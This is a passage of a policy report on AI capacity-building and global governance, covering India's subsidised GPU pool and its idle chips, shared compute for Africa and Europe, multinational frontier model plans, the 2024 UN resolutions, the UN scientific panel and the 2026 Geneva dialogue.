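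China has put a number on one offer, the 5,000 places on specialised AI training courses for developing countries reported by Tsinghua CISS (2026), a security research centre in Beijing. Shared equally among the other 37 founding members, that would be about 135 places each, though China has not limited the offer to them. For a small ministry, even ten people who can install and test a model would be a real gain. The courses' value depends particularly on whether graduates learn to evaluate any supplier's model or mainly to operate Chinese ones.

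China also sponsored a UN resolution on capacity-building in 2024 and has joined more than 20 countries in supporting a UN training network (Karim 2026, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*). So far, Chinese companies' open models, which countries can download without joining any organization, have done more than any of these diplomatic projects to give other countries AI they can control.

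Cai and Guan, writing from Shanghai in the month of the launch, say it is easy to get developing countries to sign up. They would judge inclusion by whether those countries can evaluate models, regulate what they buy, build their own datasets and obtain computing power. They propose an international fund to help pay for this. WAICO's Council could create one, but its members would first have to agree on who pays.

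## India's subsidised compute, shared facilities and how to avoid disputes over sovereignty

India is paying for AI capacity mostly from its own budget. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that allocates 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) to compute, datasets, models and training. The Mission rents chips cheaply to Indian users who could not otherwise afford them. It has helped Indian developers train their own models, but in early 2026 most of its chips had no users.

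### How the IndiaAI Mission supplies chips

The government buys few chips itself. It invites cloud companies to bid a price for each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets the price for everyone. The companies then buy the chips and run them in their own data centres. In the first round they offered 14,517 chips against a target of 10,000, at an average of 115 rupees per chip per hour, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). Later rounds added chips and lowered prices. By March 2026 the pool had 38,231 chips, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

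The government also pays up to 40% of a user's bill, which explains why official prices differ. The lowest on-demand bid for an H100 was 153 rupees an hour, according to veda.ng, a personal website that compiles official papers and press reports. A 40% subsidy reduces that to 92 rupees, or about $1, which is the H100 price in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The average for all chips, including much weaker ones, was 65 rupees.

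Students, researchers, start-ups, small firms and government bodies can apply through the IndiaAI portal. They log in with a government digital identity, prove they are eligible and submit a proposal describing their technical approach, the expected benefit and the services they need. Requests for fewer than 5,000 chip-hours are approved automatically. A committee decides on larger requests and publishes its list on the tenth of the following month. Successful applicants have 30 days to start.

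The best-known results are two open models from Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion weights. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes training both from scratch in India on the Mission's chips. Press reports collected by veda.ng say that Sarvam was to have 4,096 H100s for six months. The bill was 2.47 billion rupees ($26 million), and the state was to cover 40% of it in exchange for securities that may become a 1–2% stake in the company. The government's Press Information Bureau describes the full amount as support.

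By July 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, and its competitions had produced 62 prototypes and 20 working applications. *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a report by news agency ANI, adds that 237 projects had received approval for 9.3 million chip-hours. That total cannot include all of Sarvam's grant, because running 4,096 chips for six months would use about 18 million chip-hours.

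### Why most of the chips stood idle

Only about a fifth of the Mission's chips were in use in March 2026. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes this to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. According to an official letter reported in the Economic Times and cited by veda.ng, companies had committed 33,099 chips, the Mission had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418. About 80% of the unused chips had therefore not been assigned to any user.

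A 40% subsidy may be too small for a university department that has to find the other 60%. Raising it for small users would address this directly, but the government has focused on helping suppliers. In October 2026 an official said there was "not enough uptake" in India, according to *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026). The government was likely to encourage suppliers to sell capacity worldwide at commercial rates. For the next 10,000 chips, it plans to buy five years of chip time in advance and pass it on to applicants.

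If the government bought every hour, it would have 438 million chip-hours. At the example prices officials gave, 57 rupees an hour for an Intel chip and 168 for an AMD one, this would cost between 25 and 74 billion rupees, or between a quarter and seven-tenths of the Mission's budget. Suppliers could borrow against this guaranteed income, but taxpayers would bear the loss if demand did not grow.

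The Mission has spent little so far. By February 2026 it had received only 3.9% of its five-year budget. A parliamentary committee asked the ministry to explain the low spending, after the government halved the Mission's initial annual allocation to 10 billion rupees for 2026–27.

*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues that the Mission should put data ahead of chips. Compute takes more than 40% of the budget, even though competition makes it cheaper every year without public money, and India's many languages give it an advantage in data. Falling prices do not rule out subsidising compute, because a start-up that needs to train a model now cannot wait for next year's chips. The idle chips are better evidence for Sahdev's view, because they suggest that something other than the supply of compute is holding Indian developers back.

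### What a small grant can buy

Suppose a university wants to adapt an open-weight model with 32 billion weights to a language the model handles badly, and its researchers have collected a billion tokens of good text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so one pass through the text takes 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰, operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need about 135 hours.

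The researchers might train the model on the text five times and mix in an equal amount of English, so that the model keeps its existing skills. That would take about 1,350 chip-hours, or a week on a server with eight chips. At 92 rupees an hour, the university would pay about 124,000 rupees, or $1,300. A grant just under the 5,000-hour limit for automatic approval would cover three attempts and leave more than 900 hours for testing.

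Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for adapting a model to a national language was far higher, in the single-digit millions of dollars. A larger model would need more compute, but much of the difference probably comes from paying people to collect and clean text, judge the answers and turn the model into a reliable service. Running the finished model on one H100 for a year at the subsidised price would add about $8,500, more than six times the cost of the training.

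### Promises at the New Delhi summit

India hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. On access, they supported a charter for spreading AI resources more widely. On safety, they called for secure and trustworthy AI and agreed to share tools and good practice. These commitments were voluntary, and the declaration set no limits on training or releasing models and promised no particular amount of compute or money. The lack of obligations probably made the declaration easier to accept for the United States, which had refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier.

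Saurabh Garg, an Indian official, chaired the summit's working group on access together with Kenya and Egypt. In a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), Garg said most countries wanted "agency in AI" as well as access to it. The group proposed a platform called Maitri, Hindi for "friendship", through which countries could share compute, datasets and open models. Each country could adopt the parts it wanted, which would avoid imposing policies on anyone but would also leave countries free not to contribute chips.

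### Shared compute in Africa and Europe

At the same session, the Kenyan technology entrepreneur Shikoh Gitau estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million chip-hours a year for training and research and has about 5% of that. Gitau had found that governments asked for compute without knowing how much they needed. The table compares these figures with the capacity of three facilities, assuming all their chips run all year.

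| | Chips | Chip-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI pool | 38,231 | 335 million |
| Jupiter supercomputer, Germany | 24,000 | 210 million |
| Planned by Cassava, an African technology company | 2,000 | 17.5 million |
| Africa's estimated need | 285 | 2.5 million |
| Available in Africa, by the same estimate | 14 | 125,000 |

The last figure presumably counts only compute that researchers can readily use, since Africa has more than 14 AI chips. The estimated need covers only what Africa requires to get started, and India's pool could supply a year's worth in under three days. That would cost $3.7 million at about 140 rupees an hour, which Business Standard gives as the lowest bid for an H100.

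Shaun Seow, who heads a network of Asian philanthropists, doubted that distant countries could share compute in practice, because signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds. That delay can spoil a service that has to respond instantly, but it makes little difference to training, since a researcher in Nairobi can send a job to Mumbai and collect the result days later. Seow also noted laws that require data to stay in the country, which are a more serious obstacle.

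Several speakers warned against building data centres that nobody would use. Martin Tisné, founder of the public-interest initiative Current AI, called existing centres that ran far below capacity "white elephants". Gitau recalled African Development Bank projects whose computers still had not been switched on three years after they were bought. Gitau ranked Nigeria first in demand for compute, but its electricity supply made it less ready to run a large facility.

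The figures support this warning. Research that needs 2.5 million chip-hours would occupy only one in seven of Cassava's planned chips, so the rest would need commercial or government customers. Gitau advises governments to prepare skilled staff, data and specific uses before spending heavily on a data centre. A country can do much of this preparation with rented or donated chip-hours.

European governments have built larger public machines. The European Union and German authorities split the cost of the Jupiter supercomputer, about €500 million, and researchers from other member states can apply for time on it. Jupiter is a single machine, whereas some fifteen companies run India's chips in separate data centres. Assuming its chips match the H100, Jupiter could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months if it did nothing else. The EU also planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000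 AI chips each by 2027.

### A frontier model built by several countries

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), working with researchers at Oxford, propose a plan that includes machines like Jupiter. The plan is for "bridge powers", countries with strong research and some compute but too little money to stay at the frontier alone. These countries would pool chips, researchers and data in a few central facilities and train frontier models together. Members could contribute in proportion to their means, as members of the European physics laboratory CERN do, and receive licences to use the results.

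Abecassis and colleagues compare this with the alternatives. Buying access to closed models is cheap at first but leaves a country at risk of being cut off. Open models reduce that risk but are, in their assessment, more than six months behind the frontier. Countries that each back a national champion duplicate one another's spending. They conclude that only a partnership could give these countries both a competitive model and control over it at an affordable cost.

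Raschka estimates that the gap has since narrowed to about three months, which makes open models a better alternative than they were in 2025. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to block the release of open models once they become dangerous enough. If that happens, a country that had relied on open models would fall behind, and the partnership would be worth more.

A leading training run is projected to cost $2.8 billion in 2027, and the cluster to perform it $10.8 billion. One-tenth of that cluster would cost about as much as the whole IndiaAI Mission. In October 2025 the known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States held the equivalent of 79,000 H100s. Working together, those clusters could have matched Grok 4's training compute in about six months, but the countries would have had to keep expanding them to stay near the frontier.

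The partners would still depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so the United States would keep influence over the hardware even though the partners shared control of the model. Countries outside the partnership would gain another possible supplier, and might find it more dependable than a single state because members with different interests would have to agree before cutting off a customer.

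### The UN panel's three routes to capacity

Most countries could not afford even a share of such a project. In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on what these countries could do instead. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises the brief's three routes: using existing AI systems, running or adapting open models, and building one's own. The panel advises countries to choose based on the problem, their resources and their priorities.

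The panel again found that existing systems perform worse and have weaker safeguards in many underrepresented languages. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* says that test questions written with native speakers let a country check a system for itself before relying on it.

For the second route, the panel finds that developers have adapted language models at modest cost using open models, rented compute and carefully selected local data. It considers data the most reusable investment and the one that currently receives the least money, which supports Sahdev's criticism of India's budget. A well-made collection of Chichewa speech, for example, can help train new models after chips have worn out and earlier models have gone out of date.

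A country that builds its own systems need not attempt a frontier model. The panel recommends narrower tools, citing documented benefits from applications built for specific tasks in health and farming. It considers the effect of frontier models on national productivity still uncertain. Sarvam's models fall between a narrow tool and the frontier, and they cost far more than adapting an existing model would have.

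The panel adds that countries taking these routes can avoid many of AI's risks, which is true of the risks from their own systems. But a clinic that uses only a narrow model to read scans is still exposed to an attacker with a frontier model, so the country also needs defensive tools and people who can use them.

### Aid without unwanted conditions

Capacity-building can cause a dispute over sovereignty when a donor uses it to change the recipient's policies. A donor can reduce this risk by letting the recipient say what it needs. Gitau approached the UN Development Programme in Italy with a figure for Africa's needs, and the programme said it could donate 1.5 million chip-hours. Those hours would be worth about $2.2 million at the lowest Indian bid for an H100. The chip pools proposed at Bridgetown in November could work the same way, with recipients stating how many hours they need and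 for what.

Donors will still want some conditions. A rule against reselling donated chip-hours is reasonable because it protects the donation, but a demand that the recipient exclude a rival's telephone equipment serves an unrelated aim. Recipients are more likely to accept reasonable conditions if they help write them. The Montreal Protocol's fund made this possible by giving developing countries half the seats on its committee. Equal votes can slow decisions, but the fund was still able to make them.

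### Protection against a foreign off switch

Local ownership protects a country better than having a data centre on its territory. India has promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from data centres in India. Indian courts would have some power over these data centres, but the foreign owners could still stop the service. Most of the IndiaAI pool belongs to Indian companies, including Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta. The government also plans to control 3,000 chips of its own.

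A ministry could keep a working backup for much less. At one byte per weight, Sarvam's larger model fits on two H100s. Renting both all year at the unsubsidised price of 153 rupees per GPU-hour would cost about $28,000. The ministry would also need staff to test the backup regularly, or it might discover during a crisis that its software no longer worked with the model.

Owning the chips does not remove American influence over them. If Indian companies sell capacity worldwide, the US rule of November 2026 could limit how much they provide to Chinese customers. If Washington restricted replacements, India would need American approval or another source of chips. A backup therefore guarantees several years of service at best, which is still far better than losing a model within hours.

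When a machine is too expensive for one country, joint ownership can prevent any single government from switching the service off. Jupiter, for example, is jointly funded, though it stands in Germany and the German authorities have practical control over it. A regional facility in Africa would raise the same concern about its host country. Members could reduce the risk by keeping copies of their models and data at home and writing guaranteed shares of chip time into the founding treaty.

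### Data that stay at home

A health ministry may refuse shared compute if using it means sending patient records abroad. One solution is federated learning, in which each country trains a copy of the same model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator. The coordinator combines these changes and returns the updated model for another round. Abecassis and colleagues cite work by the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol as evidence that countries can pool compute this way.

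The network load is manageable. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, every exchange transfers 16 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. But each country needs its own chips and engineers, and the changes to the weights can reveal some of the underlying data unless developers add further protection.

India has also built AIKosh, a national platform for datasets and models, with a budget of about 2 billion rupees ($21 million). By February 2026 it held 7,541 datasets, according to the Press Information Bureau. Such a platform lets a government set the terms on which foreign developers use its data. Gitau has suggested that technology companies wanting African data should supply compute in return. That could be a fair exchange if patients and other people described in the data have a say, since a government could also give away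 its citizens' privacy.

### Several suppliers

India has reduced its dependence on any one company by approving 15 cloud providers and accepting chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. In the third round, suppliers offered 1,050 Google chips alongside Nvidia's, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. If one provider raises its prices or fails, users can move to another.

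Using chips from several suppliers can cost more. AMD's MI300X costs 168 rupees an hour and Nvidia's H100 costs 153, so a project using 5,000 hours would pay about $800 more for the AMD chip before the subsidy. The AMD chip's larger memory can justify the difference. Engineers may also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, and for a small team their time could cost more than the extra rent.

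But all five chip companies are American, so this arrangement protects India much better against a supplier's decisions than against the US government's. According to the ministry's Digital India website, chips of this kind are "primarily manufactured in one country". A buyer could add Chinese chips, but supplies are limited and using some of them may bring American penalties. For now, a smaller country can gain more practical independence from open models that run on several makers' chips than from searching for hardware free of foreign control.

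### Tests run by the country itself

Safety checks can also cause a dispute if a foreign inspector has to examine a government's systems. A country can run the tests itself when deciding whether a hospital should use a model. India has funded tools for this, including an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms and a framework for testing language models. But safety receives only about 0.2% of the Mission's budget, around $2.2 million over five years. Woodward and Rogoyski estimated that national testing and technical staff would cost tens of millions a year.

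A small country can start by testing models in the languages and services it knows best. If a native speaker needs ten minutes to write each test request and check the answer, 3,000 requests would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. A perfect score on that many requests in Chichewa would be as reassuring as the same score in English, provided the requests resemble those the model will receive in use. Neighbouring countries could share the questions and repeat one another's tests, which would save money and expose careless work.

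Local testing cannot settle every dispute about inspection. If governments agree to limit frontier training, they will want independent evidence that each other's data centres comply. Under nuclear safeguards, a state can reject individual inspectors it distrusts but cannot refuse inspection altogether. An AI agreement could adopt this partial compromise and send inspectors only to the few facilities large enough for frontier training, leaving hospitals, universities and most national data centres to local testers.

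## The United Nations: two resolutions, a scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

Since 2024, UN members have adopted two resolutions on AI, created a scientific panel and started a yearly dialogue. None of these obliges a country to restrain its AI developers or share their technology. Governments would need a treaty to send inspectors into one another's data centres, and UN members have not begun to negotiate one. But most governments have taken part in the UN's work on AI, including many that belong to no other international AI initiative.

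### An American resolution and a Chinese one

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The United States led the drafting of this resolution, the UN's first on AI. In July, the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese-led text that encourages training, joint laboratories and other help for developing countries. Both resolutions are non-binding and cover only civilian AI.

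The two drafts started with mostly different sponsors. Fifty-five countries sponsored the American one, including much of Europe, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The Chinese draft, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), had 28 sponsors, including Cuba, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia sponsored both. Both drafts later gained sponsors. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored the American resolution, and over 140 sponsored the Chinese one.

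The table compares what governments agreed to in each.

| | American-led resolution (78/265) | Chinese-led resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 17 kinds of measure, including tests before release and reports of incidents afterwards | A general aim of minimising risks |
| Harmful systems | A call to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | A reminder to respect human rights |
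| Help for developing countries | Money, skills, data and compute | Money, skills and infrastructure, with no mention of compute |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms |
| National choice | Each country keeps its own approach to regulation | Aid follows the recipient's needs, policies and priorities |
| Discrimination | Mostly biased algorithms, with a clause on business | Biased algorithms, with a separate paragraph on business |

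The American resolution is much more detailed on safety, but its strongest language concerns human rights. The Assembly calls on governments to stop using AI systems that pose "undue risks" to those rights, and leaves each government to decide which risks are undue. The text mentions the most advanced models only in a clause encouraging people to share information about risks. A government could follow the whole resolution without limiting how anyone trains a frontier model.

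The two texts are more alike on aid than their titles suggest. Both begin with the same promise to bridge "artificial intelligence and other digital divides". The American text is in some ways more specific, since the Assembly mentions helping developing countries to use compute only there. Neither text would force anyone to hand over technology, because "mutually agreed terms" allow the owner to refuse.

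Both resolutions protect national sovereignty without using the word. The American text lets governments promote safe AI through their "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches", so a country can regulate as lightly or as strictly as it likes. Both texts tie aid to the recipient's priorities, which gives a developing country an argument against unwanted conditions. In the Chinese text, the General Assembly also notes with concern that actions contrary to the UN Charter could hinder AI development. It does not specify which actions, but China probably had foreign sanctions and export controls in mind.

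Discrimination has two meanings in the resolutions. One is the unfair treatment of people, for example by a biased hiring algorithm, which both resolutions encourage governments to counter. The other is the unfair treatment of countries and their companies. The American resolution mentions a "non-discriminatory business environment" in a paragraph mostly about the private sector. China gave nearly the same phrase its own paragraph and addressed it to the whole international community. The United States supported the Chinese resolution, but on the day the Assembly adopted it, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used similar language to criticise a proposed US rule limiting American investment in Chinese AI and chips. He said such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment.

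Both resolutions passed without a vote partly because of careful preparation. The American delegate said the United States had worked with more than 120 countries on its text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Each text also contained something the other side wanted. Fu called the resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role.

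The resolutions were also easy to agree to because neither required a government to pay a set amount, change an export rule or limit a model. By leaving out military AI, governments avoided the main American reason for keeping advanced chips from China. Consensus on these terms gives little indication of whether the United States and China could agree on actual limits, though it shows that in 2024 neither wanted to be seen opposing safety or aid.

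### The compact and the panel

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology attached to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. In the compact, they decided to create a scientific panel on AI and begin a global dialogue on governing the technology. They settled the details in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which they adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025.

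The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year the panel reviews existing research in a report that has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may tell governments that safeguards are failing, but not which law to pass. The co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in the first report because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

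Governments agreed that the dialogue would meet for up to two days a year and cover seven themes, with safe and trustworthy AI listed first and capacity gaps second. They provided little money. The UN secretariat has to support both the panel and the dialogue from existing resources, and delegates from developing countries rely on voluntary contributions for travel support. Military AI is excluded, as it was in the earlier resolutions.

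### The vote of February 2026

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, chose a list of 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly could have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026, 117 countries voted for the list, and the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote.

The American delegate objected to the panel "with sovereignty in mind" and called both the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

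This objection is weak as a case against the panel itself. The panel's forty scientists are not allowed to recommend policy, let alone regulate an American company, and the same US administration had let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus six months earlier. The objection makes more sense as a warning about what might follow. Governments often use scientific assessments to justify rules, and a country whose companies lead the field has the most to lose from rules that others write.

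Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia, whom it described as helping to manage a leading state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. It would therefore be a mistake to count all four countries as opponents of a UN role in AI.

Supporters also wanted different things from the panel. China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain cared more about how the panel's members would weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and asked them to publish their procedures. Uruguay spoke for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries. It regretted that there had been a vote and called for rules that gave developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance.

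### A $3 billion fund and a training network

The UN has mostly had to ask for money for capacity-building. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked Secretary-General Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that take into account an advisory body's proposal for a global fund on AI (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*).

Guterres reported back in 2025 with a long list of options. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes several of them:

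- Bonds would raise money from investors at once, and donors would repay it later from their pledges. This would help only if donors had made firm pledges.
- Creditors could forgive a country's debt if its government spent on AI capacity instead. An indebted government might welcome the relief but prefer to spend the money on clinics.
- Development banks could finance projects jointly with the fund.
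- The fund could pay grants only when a project met agreed targets. This would discourage waste, such as computers that nobody switches on, but it could also favour countries that already have the staff to meet targets.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for basic skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI ecosystems. According to the United Nations text of the speech, this is less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. The target is also about 1% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

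If $3 billion were shared equally among the Group of 77, each country would get about $22 million. That could pay for a lot of training and adapted models, but by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, national testing and technical staff alone might use it up in about a year. The fund would therefore need regular contributions or have to concentrate on facilities that several countries share.

The UN has publicised the target widely but seems to have published no total for pledges. Donors may be cautious partly because the fund would offer them little in return. Rich countries paid into the Montreal Protocol's fund because they needed developing countries to give up CFCs, whereas a donor to the AI fund would get goodwill and perhaps some new customers. Guterres argued that wider use of AI would benefit the companies building it, but a company can gain those customers even if it leaves others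 to pay.

The UN has had more success recruiting members for the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which costs far less than a fund. More than 20 countries have joined, including China. A network can spread teaching materials and put a ministry in touch with experienced testers elsewhere, but it cannot by itself give anyone the computing power to use what they have learned.

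### How governments and others ranked their priorities

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, El Salvador's and Estonia's UN ambassadors, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, had spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a statement from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Most other groups put safety first.

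This is weaker evidence of the divide between safety and capacity-building than it looks, because respondents did not have to choose between the two or say which mattered more. On the form that the OECD (2026) filled in, they could select up to four of the dialogue's seven themes that reflected "your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", and were then asked to explain their choice.

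ITU does not explain how the organisers turned these choices into rankings. If they counted how often each group chose a theme, groups that made very similar choices could have ended up with different rankings. Suppose that 90 of 100 governments chose capacity-building and 85 chose safety, while the figures for 100 campaign groups were the reverse. Capacity-building would rank first for governments and safety for campaign groups, even though at least 75 of each had chosen both.

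The wording of the question may also have affected the answers. A ministry in Malawi can run a training programme but cannot supervise a laboratory in California. Its officials might well choose capacity-building when asked where they planned to engage actively, even if they were just as worried about safety. A research institute that evaluates models would have reason to choose safety, because that is where it can act.

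The submissions came through an open call, so the respondents were not a representative sample. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. These figures suggest that the concern for safety is not confined to rich countries. The Global South Alliance, a coalition from developing countries, said in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that a successful dialogue would define "AI red lines", meaning uses that are unacceptable because of their risks to human rights, democracy and society.

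The result is relevant to negotiations because governments, unlike the other groups, can sign treaties, and they put capacity-building first. An agreement that offered only safety rules would probably attract few of them, but nothing in the survey suggests they would reject safety rules that came with help building capacity.

### What the co-chairs heard in Geneva

More than 3,000 people attended the Geneva dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres opened the meeting by saying that any future agreement should put safety first and that billions of people needed better access to AI, as allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

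The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The European Commission's Roberto Viola wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the American presence as "working level". Aneja and Gupta write of the American "absence". That overstates the case, but they are right that a junior delegation from the leading AI power sends a political signal.

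*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" identified in the co-chairs' summary. Participants broadly agreed that AI could do a great deal for development if governments weighed its opportunities against its risks and built capacity as well as access. They thought gaps in computing power, data and skills still determined which countries could develop and govern AI, and that closing them would take sustained investment. They wanted to protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life. They also agreed that no government or company could govern AI alone, and that the UN was a good place to bring existing efforts together.

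Safe and trustworthy AI had its own session in Geneva but is not one of these four areas, which address it only in references to risks and to protecting children. The four areas include nothing about frontier models, limits on training or who should test a system before its release. Agreeing that countries need more capacity was evidently easier than agreeing on what to restrict.

The co-chairs also wrote the summary themselves, so governments did not have to approve each point. The governments' own statements show less agreement, especially on human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, Japan, or Türkiye. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all mentioned human rights. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, and joint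 statements tend to leave out whatever a bloc's members disagree about, so the group's omission does not mean that all its members are indifferent to the subject.

The scholars also found that delegations said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. The one recurring theme was universal access to AI, together with governments' ability to set conditions on it. The scholars think the dialogue could produce commitments on this theme. The combination is promising because a government that sets conditions on the AI it imports is also regulating safety.

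### Separate texts or a joint policy

UN members have discussed safety and capacity-building together for more than two years, but they have mostly kept the two subjects separate. Each has its own resolution, theme in the dialogue's mandate, box on the questionnaire and session in Geneva. A government that cares about only one can quote the text it prefers and ignore the other.

The UN's AI texts do not make aid conditional on accepting safety rules, or safety rules conditional on rich countries providing aid. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, linked developing countries' obligations to the aid they received. Governments that fear conditionality may prefer the UN's approach, but it gives neither side any new leverage over the other.

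The UN has not kept safety and capacity-building entirely separate, however. In the American resolution, the Assembly links wider participation in AI to keeping systems safe around the world. The scientific panel has done more to connect the two subjects, because the same experts examine both in the same reports. Its brief on capacity, for instance, also dealt with weak safeguards in neglected languages. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the panel's first report had taken the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security. The report covers computing power and also describes how methods for controlling AI lag behind its abilities.

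The second dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, gives governments a chance to go further. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the co-chairs use the panel's work to guide these consultations. Help with testing would be an obvious priority to propose, since it serves both aims. If governments chose it, they could direct part of the proposed fund to it without first settling their argument about frontier models.

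The resolution calls for a dialogue every year but makes arrangements only for 2026 and 2027. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

### A smaller UN role or a larger one

The American government would prefer the UN to stay out of AI governance. A defender of this view can point out that the UN has few engineers, that its members include governments hostile to free speech, and that a forum of 193 countries moves more slowly than AI does. Countries can instead cooperate in smaller groups, as the United States and 34 others did in June 2026 when they signed a statement on economic opportunities from AI.

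A drawback of smaller groups is that their founders choose the members and the agenda. Before the dialogue began, most countries belonged to none of the main groups. Spain's delegate told the Assembly in February that AI creates an interdependence that requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 supports that point.

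Others, such as Aneja and Gupta, think the UN does far too little. They want it to move from dialogue to obligations, including mandatory disclosures by frontier AI companies and enforceable red lines. They argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of AI's harms, so more discussion of those harms serves little purpose. They also question the assumption, shared by both sides in Geneva, that more access to AI is good in itself. A government can spend scarce money on an unreliable system that mainly benefits its foreign supplier.

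The South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries, emphasised money when it told the dialogue that governments needed to carry out their commitments, with financing and measurable progress. Guterres went further in November and asked governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

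These proposals would all be hard to carry out because the General Assembly cannot compel a state to regulate its companies, and the United States, which has the most important AI companies, objects even to a panel of scientists. Aneja and Gupta accept that the UN lacks the authority to enforce commitments. Some of their suggestions would avoid this problem, such as helping governments write purchasing standards and demand information from the companies that sell to them. For example, several African health ministries could insist on the same safety tests without American consent.

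One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra, without creating new rules. That role would suit the network and the panel better than it would suit those who want binding limits. It also depends on who leads the UN. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of his successor critical. That person will inherit a fund that has a target but no published pledges, and a dialogue with one more meeting arranged.

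## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI and the replies of developing countries

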